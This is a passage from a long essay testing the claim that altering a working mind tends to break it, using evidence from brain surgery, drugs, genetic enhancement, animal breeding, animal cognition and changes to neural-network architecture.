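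A further objection, from a reader who cited the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, is that biological systems are robust and don't generally depend on exact concentrations of chemicals. He added that a system which resists accidental failure will also resist deliberate changes. Caffeine, for example, keeps people awake by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes them sleepy, but the brain of a regular coffee drinker seems to respond by making more receptors. The drinker then needs coffee just to feel normal, and gets a headache without it. The fragility claim predicts that altering a brain will break it, but a robust brain may instead cancel the alteration and leave its owner sane but no cleverer.

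Kitano has also argued that systems that evolve to withstand common disturbances can be extremely vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. His work therefore supports the objection for changes like those brains have often faced, such as a small shift in one neurotransmitter, but not for an implant or a doubled cortex.

The brain's ability to adapt also weakens the claim that each change uses up some of its tolerance for further change. One reader proposed enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, waiting a few years for the rest of the brain to adjust, and then enlarging it again. Human evolution did something similar, roughly tripling the size of the brain in about three million years. Selection adjusted the other parts of the brain to each enlargement, which became part of the ancestral range for the next. But selection also eliminated the enlargements that failed.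 A person who enlarges his own brain can adapt only within one lifetime, and doesn't have thousands of generations of selection to remove the changes that don't work.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested avoiding the problem of balance by speeding up every part of the brain in the same proportion. Evolution could not make neurons much faster, so Algernon's Law would not apply, and signals would still reach each part with the same relative timing. Hanson also thought that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere, and then searching for better relative sizes for the parts, was a good bet. This is less convincing, because doubling the number of neurons more than doubles the number of connections needed for each neuron to reach the same share of the others.

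Another reader replied that a faster brain would still have to learn from a world running at the old speed. A touch on the fingertip takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain. To a brain running ten times as fast, the delay would seem like 200 milliseconds, and a brain learns partly by noticing which events happen close together in time. Hanson's proposal would work best for a brain simulated on a computer, where the simulation could speed up the body and surroundings too. Even then, the mind would think faster but wouldn't draw better conclusions from the same evidence.

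### Trained and designed minds

A version of Algernon's Law applies to neural networks, with training in place of evolution. If one small change to the weights would clearly have reduced a network's errors on its training data, training would probably have made that change. But developers usually stop training because they run out of time or money, not because the network has reached a local optimum, so easy improvements may remain. Training may also reward something other than sound reasoning, just as natural selection rewarded having children.

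The birth canal limits the size of a human brain at birth, but developers can build larger networks if they can pay for the computers. Larger networks have generally performed better. But this is weak evidence that enlarging an existing mind is safe, because developers usually train the larger network from the start, so its parts develop together. Adding neurons to a trained network would be more like enlarging an adult's frontal cortex.

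The ancestral-range argument carries over more directly to neural networks. Training adjusts each weight while the others have particular values, so a weight may work only in combination with those values. Developers can reduce this dependence with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training so that none depends too heavily on particular others. They can also retrain a network after altering it, so that the remaining parts can adapt. Developers need experiments to find out how much change a given network tolerates, and evidence from human brains can't settle the question.

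The argument is even weaker for a mind that people design piece by piece. An engineer can test a component by itself on every kind of input it should handle, including inputs the current mind would never produce. The range of inputs it can handle then depends on the engineer's foresight, not its history. Hanson's uniform speed-up is also routine for ordinary software, which usually gives the same answers on a faster chip. And a newly designed program has not been through a long search like evolution or training, so Algernon's Law doesn't imply that its easy improvements have already been found.

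## What happens when human and animal brains are altered

Altered brains are a direct test of what Yudkowsky wrote about people. If a brain works only within a narrow range, large changes should usually ruin a person's reasoning, and small ones should often damage it.

### Losing half a brain

A hemispherectomy is the largest change surgeons deliberately make to a brain. Some children have severe epilepsy that begins in one half of the brain and that drugs don't control. Surgeons remove that half or, more commonly, disconnect it from the rest. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome* reports that two thirds of 170 children had no seizures at their last check, typically about five years after surgery.

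Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, compared test results from before and after surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Of the 53 children who took the tests again, an average of about five years later, 34 had an IQ within 15 points of their earlier score. Eleven had dropped by more than 15 points, and eight had gained more than 15.

Those earlier scores were often low, so half a brain does not work as well as a whole one. Among 35 people who took intelligence tests an average of nearly 13 years after surgery, IQs ranged from 42 to 98. The average was 81 for those who had lost the right half and 63 for those who had lost the left. The group included no one who couldn't speak. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that six of 23 patients had severe cognitive impairment, although five had shown signs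 of it before the operation. Two other patients finished university. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* mentions a 26-year-old man with above-average language and intelligence who had lost his left hemisphere at five.

The left hemisphere handles most language in most people, so losing it is a good test of whether other parts of the brain can take over. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, describe six children in Paris who lost the use of it between the ages of four and eight. Their understanding of speech returned to normal over the next three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy* reports that, among patients who had a hemispherectomy in childhood, age at surgery did not predict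 who would have cognitive problems, although doctors often attribute such recoveries to the flexibility of young brains.

Hemispherectomy results overstate how much a healthy brain could lose and still function. Disease had usually damaged the removed half already, and the other half may have taken over some of its work before surgery. The operation can also help the remaining half by ending the seizures that disrupted it. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery* combines 57 studies of 2,593 children who had various operations, most of them much smaller than hemispherectomy. Children whose seizures stopped gained about 5.6 IQ points, and the others gained about 0.2. Even so, many people with half a brain can talk, go to school and form sensible beliefs. They have less computing power than other people, but that doesn't make them unsound under the definition of sound reasoning.

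### Slow damage

Brains also cope well with some tumors. Surgeons who remove a glioma, a tumor that grows among the brain's supporting cells, often keep the patient awake and pass a small current through one patch of the brain at a time. If the patient stops talking, they leave that patch alone. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of such cases, reports that when patients came back for a second operation, some patches that had been essential the first time no longer were, because other parts of the brain had taken over.

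The same review reports that slow-growing gliomas cause obvious deficits less often than strokes or fast-growing tumors, and suggests that rapid damage may overwhelm the brain's ability to reorganize. *Role of Functional Imaging Techniques to Assess Motor and Language Cortical Plasticity* reaches a similar conclusion. *The Effect of Right Temporal Lobe Gliomas on Left and Right Hemisphere* disagrees in part, because its three patients showed similar changes in brain activity although their tumors differed in aggressiveness. It argues that a tumor's size and location matter as well as its speed. Speed is clearly not the only factor, but three patients are too few to overturn the general pattern.

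This supports the reader of Yudkowsky's essay who proposed enlarging the frontal cortex a little and waiting for the rest of the brain to adjust. However, a brain that recovers from a tumor is regaining an ability it used to have, and nobody knows whether a brain would adjust as well to new tissue.

### A small dose of ketamine

Ketamine provides much better evidence for fragility. It is an anesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors, molecules on neurons that respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. Researchers typically give volunteers about 0.65 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about 45 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. That is too little to put them to sleep but enough to cause some symptoms of schizophrenia.

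*Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 studies in which a total of 725 healthy people received ketamine on one occasion and a placebo on another. Ketamine temporarily raised ratings of suspiciousness, strange thoughts, hallucinations and disorganized thinking by about 1.5 standard deviations, and ratings of emotional withdrawal and blunted feelings by about 1.2.

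Volunteers' scores rose by an average of 18 points on a standard symptom scale that runs from 30 to 210. A healthy volunteer starts near the bottom of the scale, so this rise would bring them to about 50. Stefan Leucht and colleagues found in 2005 that patients whom doctors considered mildly ill scored about 58. The average volunteer therefore had milder symptoms than most patients, though Beck and colleagues calculate that the same rise in a patient with schizophrenia could turn a mild illness into a marked one. The true average rise is probably smaller, because Beck and colleagues used results from the highest dose and the worst moment in each study, and found signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished.

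How fast the drug is given seems to matter here too. Psychotic symptoms increased about twice as much in volunteers who received a quick first dose before a slow infusion as in those who received only the slow infusion, although only two studies tested the slow infusion alone.

Forty-five milligrams of ketamine can distort a healthy person's thinking within minutes, while some people lose half their brain and still reason well. The difference makes sense if tolerance depends on where a change acts. Removing one hemisphere leaves the other's chemistry intact, but ketamine interferes with the same type of receptor throughout the brain, so no unaffected part can take over.

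### Drugs that are meant to help

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil, which students and office workers use to get more done. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took one of the drugs or a placebo each time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which one had been given.

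The volunteers then worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing from 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Picking the items with the most value per unit of weight solves an easy problem but often fails on a hard one. The volunteers found the best answer about half the time. The drugs didn't clearly change that, but the average value of the answers fell slightly. People also put in more effort, spending about 29 seconds longer on a problem after methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer after dextroamphetamine, and moving items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could have been due to chance.

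Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs raise motivation but reduce the quality of effort, which they measure as the average value gained per move. That average falls whenever people make more moves and end up with about the same value, so the drop does not prove that they were thinking less clearly. Better evidence is that people's first full knapsack shared fewer items with the best one when they were on the drugs, which suggests they chose less systematically from the start.

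The drugs also seemed to reverse people's ranks. Those who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Luck could explain why the best performers fell back towards the average, but not why they fell below it. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate also tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is harder to believe because the two drugs work in similar ways. The results for individuals need replication before anyone relies on them.

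Drugs also increased effort in a chess experiment, but their effect on quality was more favorable. In 2017, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo to 39 players, who played about 3,000 fifteen-minute games against a computer. On the drugs, players thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time. The drugs made no clear difference to results across all games, but methylphenidate and modafinil improved results in games that players didn't lose on time. Extra persistence may be more useful in chess than in packing a knapsack, when players have enough time.

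Memory benefits more reliably from stimulants. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people recall what they have learned, mainly when they are tested after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or planning. The gains are modest, and the drugs don't ruin the minds of most people who take them.

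Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, expect enhancements to have downsides because parts of the brain compete for limited capacity. For example, a person who focuses better on one task is more likely to miss something important elsewhere. Fallon, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2017), in *The Neurocognitive Cost of Enhancing Cognition with Methylphenidate*, found that methylphenidate made people better at ignoring distractions but worse at updating what they were holding in working memory.

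Colzato and colleagues go too far in suggesting that gains and losses might always cancel out. They also argue that people usually think best with a medium level of a neurotransmitter, so the same dose can help someone who has too little and harm someone who has enough. If so, a person with too little could improve without losing anything. Sleep likewise makes a tired person better at almost everything.

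They also mention a drawback that matters more for self-modification. Modafinil keeps tired people alert, but it makes them overestimate how well they are doing. Someone who took it and then judged whether it was working would be using distorted judgment, which is a reason to rely on test scores or on somebody who hasn't taken the drug. The third step of Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like this, where a change to a mind makes it worse at judging the next change.

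### Electric currents

In 2013, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh looked for hidden drawbacks of electrical brain stimulation. Over six days, volunteers learned invented symbols that stood for numbers while a weak current passed through their heads. The researchers measured how quickly the volunteers learned and whether they came to recognize the symbols' meanings automatically. To test for automatic recognition, they showed two symbols of different sizes and asked which was physically larger. Someone who can't help noticing the meanings will hesitate when the larger symbol stands for the smaller number.

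Stimulating the parietal cortex, which helps people process numbers, made volunteers learn faster but made what they learned less automatic. Stimulating part of the frontal cortex did the opposite. "We can't ask for everything without paying a price," said Cohen Kadosh, whose team ran the experiment, in *Brain-Boosting Technique Might Help Some Functions While Hurting Others* (MIT Technology Review, 2013). But he added that the team had not seen the same tradeoff in some other tasks, and that different stimulation settings might reduce it.

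According to Time, only 19 young adults took part, in three groups. With six or seven people in a group, one or two unusual learners could change the result. An earlier experiment suggests that the impairment also came partly from the stimulation settings. Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, stimulated the parietal cortex and found that people processed the new symbols more automatically with one direction of current and less automatically with the reverse. The benefit was still there six months later. Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, report that the parietal group in 2013 received the direction of current that had produced the worse result in 2010.

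Lazzaro and colleagues reviewed 26 experiments on brain stimulation and number skills, with an average of 37 people in each, and counted 20 as successes. The benefits seldom spread to tasks that people had not practiced. In one experiment, volunteers spent five days judging which of two groups of dots was larger while receiving a randomly varying current. Four months later they were still better at it, and they did no better or worse than others on related number tasks. The researchers found no harm from this enhancement, but they tested only a few abilities and could have missed harm to others. Small experiments are more likely to be published if their results are positive, so the true success rate is probably lower than 20 out of 26.

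### Mice with better memories

Geneticists can make more precise changes in mice. *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues, 1999) describes mice with extra NR2B in the front part of the brain. NR2B is part of the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks, and keeps the receptor active for longer. The mice were better than ordinary littermates at finding a hidden platform in a pool of water and at remembering where they had received an electric shock. They also learned more quickly that a place had become safe. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the same change improved memory in rats.

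Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the "Doogie" mice Bostrom and colleagues mention reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation. The extra NR2B had also reached parts of the brain that process pain. This side effect is unpleasant but unrelated to how well the mice reason.

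Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, lists 47 genetic changes that improve memory. Some of the others do interfere with learning:

| Change to the mice | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| More of the enzyme AC1 | Recognizing objects | Unlearning a fear |
| Less activity of the enzyme calcineurin | Remembering fears and bad tastes | Unlearning them |
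| No FKBP12, a regulator of protein production, in the brain | Remembering where a shock happened | Learning that a platform had moved |
| A short burst of the protein p25 | Learning mazes and fears | Learning in general, if the protein stays active for long |
| No Dicer1, an enzyme that helps control other genes, in adults | Learning mazes and fears | Nothing found in up to 14 weeks |

In three of these cases, the mice remembered better but had more trouble changing their minds. That would be a serious fault in a reasoner, and a test of memory alone would not detect it. The NR2B mice, however, got better at both.

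Lee says that most changes to genes active in the brain make memory worse, so altering them at random would usually do harm. But 47 successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single change can never improve a brain. They don't refute Algernon's Law, which is about leaving descendants. Laboratory mice have plenty of food and no predators, and few researchers have checked whether mice with better memories would survive in the wild.

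### What human genes suggest about reachable gains

People differ by millions of small genetic changes, which amount to a huge natural experiment on human brains. Some of the changes do considerable damage. In 2021, Guillaume Huguet and colleagues studied missing and duplicated stretches of DNA in about 24,000 people and estimated that roughly 10,000 genes, about half of all protein-coding genes, affect cognitive ability when the number of copies changes. Very damaging variants tend to stay rare because their carriers have fewer children.

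Common genetic variants have tiny effects, because they have had many generations to spread and natural selection would have removed most of them if they did much harm. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of three million people and found almost 4,000 variants linked to how long someone stays in school, which is a rough indicator of cognitive ability. A typical variant made a difference of a week or two. The researchers also looked for common variants where two copies didn't have simply twice the effect of one, and found no clear case.

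Small effects tend to add up in this way for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. If each change moves a brain only slightly, the second will usually do about as much as it would have alone. But effects can look additive when they aren't. Suppose that two variants each add one IQ point, but having both lowers IQ by ten. If 1% of people carry each variant, only one person in 10,000 carries both, so the loss would hardly show up in a survey, but putting both variants into an embryo would cause it in full. This is less of a worry with variants that half the population carries, since for almost every pair of them, millions of people already have both.

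In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hsu used this evidence to estimate how high human intelligence could go. If 10,000 places in the genome affected intelligence equally, and each person had an even chance of getting the better or worse version at each, people would have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. Hsu estimated that this would amount to more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything in that range.

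Effects that add up across the normal range may not still add up at 100 standard deviations, which nobody has ever reached. But under the same model, smaller gains look quite safe. A person with 5,500 of the better versions would be 10 standard deviations above average, almost certainly further than anyone who has ever lived. Yet she would differ from an average person at no more places than two ordinary people differ from each other, which is about 5,000. The differences would be new only in that so many of them pointed the same way.

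This kind of enhancement also meets the evolutionary optimality challenge well, because harmful mutations keep appearing and selection is slow to remove those with tiny effects.

Selecting among embryos produces much smaller gains. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points if geneticists could read all the common variants that matter. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 points with the knowledge available then. Neither gain would take a child outside the range in which human brains already work, because the parents could have had any of the embryos naturally.

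### How far breeders have pushed plants and animals

Hsu and others point out that breeders have pushed some traits far beyond their natural range. In 1896, scientists at the University of Illinois started with a variety of corn that contained about 4.7% oil and began planting only the kernels with the most oil. After a hundred generations, the corn contained more than 20% oil, a shift of more than 20 standard deviations. When breeders began selecting some of the corn for low oil after 48 generations, its oil content went back down, so the useful variation had not run out. In 2004, Cathy Laurie and colleagues traced the change to at least 50 places in the genome, most with small effects that added up.

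Breeding corn for high oil had drawbacks. The high-oil strain yields much less grain than commercial corn, which breeders selected for yield. The researchers also bred a low-oil strain but stopped after nearly 90 generations, when its kernels had hardly any oil left and often failed to sprout.

Broiler chickens show more serious side effects. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. But in a survey of 51,000 British broilers, Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) found that more than a quarter walked badly and about 3% could hardly walk. Farmers also have to ration the food of the parent birds, which would otherwise grow too heavy to breed well. Breeders had selected mainly for meat, and the legs and heart did not keep up with the extra weight.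 Yudkowsky predicted this would happen when people enlarge one part of a system whose parts evolved together. Breeding companies later began selecting for stronger legs too, which seems to have reduced the problem without stopping the birds from growing faster.

A guppy experiment by Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bears more directly on intelligence. They bred guppies for larger brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the large-brained line had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained line, and its females were better at learning to tell two quantities apart. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, the kind of trade-off Algernon's Law would suggest. The researchers did not report that the fish had become confused.

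These experiments make gains of several standard deviations in human intelligence more plausible, but the breeders tested every generation in a field or a barn and discarded the failures. A geneticist who edited hundreds of variants in one embryo would skip those tests, and couldn't ethically discard a child who turned out badly.

### The dispute over making people smarter

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay suggested that enhancing people could easily drive them mad, but he now supports human enhancement. In March 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with a possible exception for AIs "trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology". In interviews that spring he said humanity should use the extra time to make people more intelligent. He thinks sufficiently enhanced people could work out how to build a superhuman AI safely, or at least recognize when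 a plan for doing so would fail.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the alternative to enhancement had changed. In 2009 he compared an enhanced brain with a carefully designed AI that could guarantee each of its upgrades. By 2023 the alternative was a huge neural network that nobody understood, and he expected it to kill everyone. An enhancement that goes wrong harms one person, and other people can notice and stop. The most promising methods have also changed. In the essay he worried about a larger frontal cortex, whereas supporters now mostly want to combine genetic variants that ordinary people already carry. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute and now campaigns for genetic enhancement, surveyed the options in 2024 and considered this the best route to large gains.

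Critics object that Yudkowsky's plan would take too long. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053, long after many researchers expect superhuman AI. Yudkowsky replies that this is why he wants AI development to stop first. His plan therefore depends on a treaty that governments have not signed.

Others doubt the size of the gains. In 2024 the company Heliospect Genomics told potential customers that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that intelligence is much less like height than such companies assume, because comparisons within families find a weaker direct effect of genes on test scores. Okbay and colleagues found that only about half of what their genetic score predicted came from a person's own genes. Some of the rest probably reflects parents who pass on their genes and also provide a home with many books. Choosing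 between embryos would gain nothing from that half, since they would all grow up in the same home.

A third objection is about safety. When a team of geneticists argued in 2025 that editing many variants in embryos might one day prevent common diseases, Shai Carmi, Hank Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied that such editing was unsafe and unproven. Geneticists often don't know which of several neighboring variants causes an effect, and a variant that lowers one risk may raise another. These problems apply at least as much to intelligence. Variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease but somewhat more autism, so the side effects of editing them would be mixed.

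Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Supporters reply that such people would be better at seeing the danger. Both could be true. Which effect is larger probably depends more on what these people want and who employs them than on how well they reason.

Some supporters want to avoid the long wait by editing the brains of adults. Two writers, GeneSmith and kman, proposed this on LessWrong in 2023. They would send gene-editing molecules into the brain to change hundreds of variants in as many neurons as possible. But many of the variants may have their effect before birth, while the brain is forming, and changing them later might achieve nothing. Some neurons would also receive more edits than others, leaving a mixture that no human brain has contained. Yudkowsky's old warning applies much more strongly to this plan than to choosing an embryo, because the plan would alter a brain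 that already works.

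## Minds built differently that reason well

Drugs, surgery and selective breeding all start from a brain that already works, so they mostly test designs close to it. Animals and machines with very different designs can show whether good reasoning also occurs outside that range. If it does, sound minds do not all resemble one another, though they could still be extremely rare.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

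In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species. Each animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, where an animal that reached straight for the food hit the wall. Great apes nearly always went round to the open end. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the test to birds of the crow family, and the ravens went round every time.

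Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised young ravens a longer series of tests in 2020, adapted from one for apes. By the age of four months, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes and communication, but not on spatial tasks. The sample is small, though the result is consistent with the cylinder test results.

Octopuses live under water and handle things with suckers, so researchers have to give them different tests, which makes the comparison less exact. In 2016, Jonas Richter and colleagues put food in an L-shaped container behind a clear wall with a tight hole. An octopus had to turn the container to pull it through the hole, sometimes pushing it away first. All seven octopuses learned to do this. They slowed down whenever the researchers changed the container's starting position or made the wall opaque, but they soon adapted.

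Birds, mammals and octopuses have very different brains. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and octopuses branched off much earlier. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The gap in computing power is smaller than those weights suggest, because birds pack their neurons more tightly. But birds lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain that scientists long considered necessary for advanced thought.

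### Similar circuits from different beginnings

Birds have a brain region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, which performs some of the functions of the mammalian neocortex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that its circuits resemble those of the neocortex and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

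Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 largely reconciled these findings. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) recorded when and where neurons formed in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were similar, but they had developed at different times, in different orders and places. A mathematical model of the circuits suggests that they evolved towards similar functional constraints, according to BCAM, the Spanish mathematics institute that contributed the model.

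In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared the types of neuron in the pallium of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with the other animals. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged much more. Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how this part of the brain develops. Birds and mammals therefore evolved similar circuits in different ways, but they started with some of the same DNA.

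The similarity between bird and mammal circuits is evidence that vertebrates can build an intelligent brain in only a few ways. Maria Tosches, who studies how vertebrate brains develop, told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building one, at least among vertebrates. She adds that qualification because of octopuses, whose brains have little in common with ours except neurons. The resemblance between birds and mammals is also only partial. *Conscious birds* reports that birds have layers and columns like those of a mammal's cortex only in areas that process the senses.

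Humans are the only lineage that does science, and even a raven that passes every test for apes can't work out what stars are made of. The animal evidence therefore shows several ways to build a clever animal but only one way to build a mind that reasons soundly about almost anything, which is consistent with the view that general intelligence is narrow. However, people with brains like ours lived for some 300,000 years and did nothing like modern science until the last few centuries. Science also needs language, writing and many generations of accumulated knowledge. The fact that crows don't do science is therefore weaker evidence against their brain design than it seems, though no crow has learned science from us either.

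### Changing the layout of a neural network

Some machines, such as language models, do reason about many subjects. Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with a step called *attention* that uses information from other words to process each word. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, called the network's *architecture*, before training sets the weights.

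In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 of the many changes researchers have proposed to this architecture. They used a model with 223 million weights and trained each version from scratch. Most changes brought no real improvement, and several did clear harm. The original model scored about 72 on a set of language tests. Using a different formula inside each layer raised that to 76, whereas replacing attention with dynamic convolution lowered it to 58 and ruined the model's translations from English to German. Another version, which used the same random attention patterns for every text, scored only 54 on the language tests but translated almost as well as the original.

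Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and models with 1.2 billion weights. They also trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores vary by chance. Of 19 changes, seven made no detectable difference, six seemed to help and six seemed to hurt. The best raised the average score on 12 tests by 0.9 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 16. So 13 of the 19 did no measurable harm, but experts had already reported that these changes were improvements, and random changes would surely do worse.

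The worst change was also hard to detect during training. It replaced the formula that divides a fixed amount of attention from each word among the others. The resulting model was only 2.4% worse at predicting text by the usual measure, but it did far worse on the tests. One of the two changes that most clearly helped the smaller model made training collapse in all three attempts with a larger model of 3 billion weights.

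These experiments show that training can produce a competent network from many different layouts, but they don't show that a trained network would stay competent if its layout were changed.

### Language models that are not ordinary transformers

Some newer language models differ more radically. A *state-space model* has no attention. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so it can process long texts with less computation but can't retain everything. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained such models with 8 billion weights. The models matched transformers on many tests but were worse at copying details from earlier in a text, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests the team used.

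In 2025 Nvidia released Nemotron-H, a family of hybrid models in which only about 8% of the layers use attention. They were about as accurate as the best open transformers of similar size, or better, and up to three times as fast.

Most language models write text one word after another. *Diffusion language models* instead start with a row of blanks and fill it in over several passes, in whatever order suits the text. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight diffusion model called LLaDA that was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, although GPT-4o was much better at recalling the line after it.

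So a model can answer questions on a wide range of subjects even when attention is scarce and word order is flexible. But these models are more alike than their designs suggest, because engineers trained all of them by gradient descent on similar collections of human writing, which contain a great deal of human reasoning. Much of their competence may come from that text, in which case they are weak evidence that very different minds could reason well without it.

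### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks with different designs might also come to work alike inside. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of that world.

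A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers that record how active its units are. The lists from two networks cannot be compared directly, because the first number in one has nothing to do with the first number in the other. Researchers instead compare which things each network represents similarly. For example, they can show a vision model 1,024 pictures and give a language model the captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many of the ten match. Huh and colleagues found that more of them match as language models get better.

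They also argue that general-purpose models should become more alike as they learn to do more, because fewer functions can solve a thousand tasks than can solve one. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that earlier researchers had called a similar idea the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike.

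The overlap is small, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) paired a vision model with a language model and found that on average only 1.35 of the ten neighbors matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When the search covered 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the average fell to 0.08. With so many pictures to choose from, both models might still match a car to other cars, but the vision model would pick cars in the same pose, while the language model would pick captions about the same make. Agreement fell much less between models that both learned from pictures, or both from text.

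Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that another kind of measure, which compares all the similarities at once instead of just the nearest neighbors, tends to give higher scores to networks with more units per layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to see what scores chance alone would produce. The correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbors stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but probably not on the distances between them.

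*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) considers whether the difference lies in the scale of the comparison or in what the measures compare, and proposes that relations between things converge on a large scale too. Its evidence is that the shortest network of links joining all the items tends to be similar across models. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure adds little to the older one.

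Shi and colleagues think the studies disagree mainly because they set different standards for calling two networks alike. They also found that the correction for chance can hide a trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model after the correction. It is therefore unclear whether networks converge on more than rough categories and close neighbors.

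### Whether similar insides mean similar reasoning

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and that researchers should look at what a network does with its representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did something like this with 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.88 in the earlier layers, before a model's activity showed whether it would answer correctly, and 0.27 in the later layers. The models seemed to take in a question in much the same way but then process it differently.

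The models were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, the reverse of the Anna Karenina scenario. Mathematics was the exception, with a higher similarity on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas there are many good ways to reason about everyday situations. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

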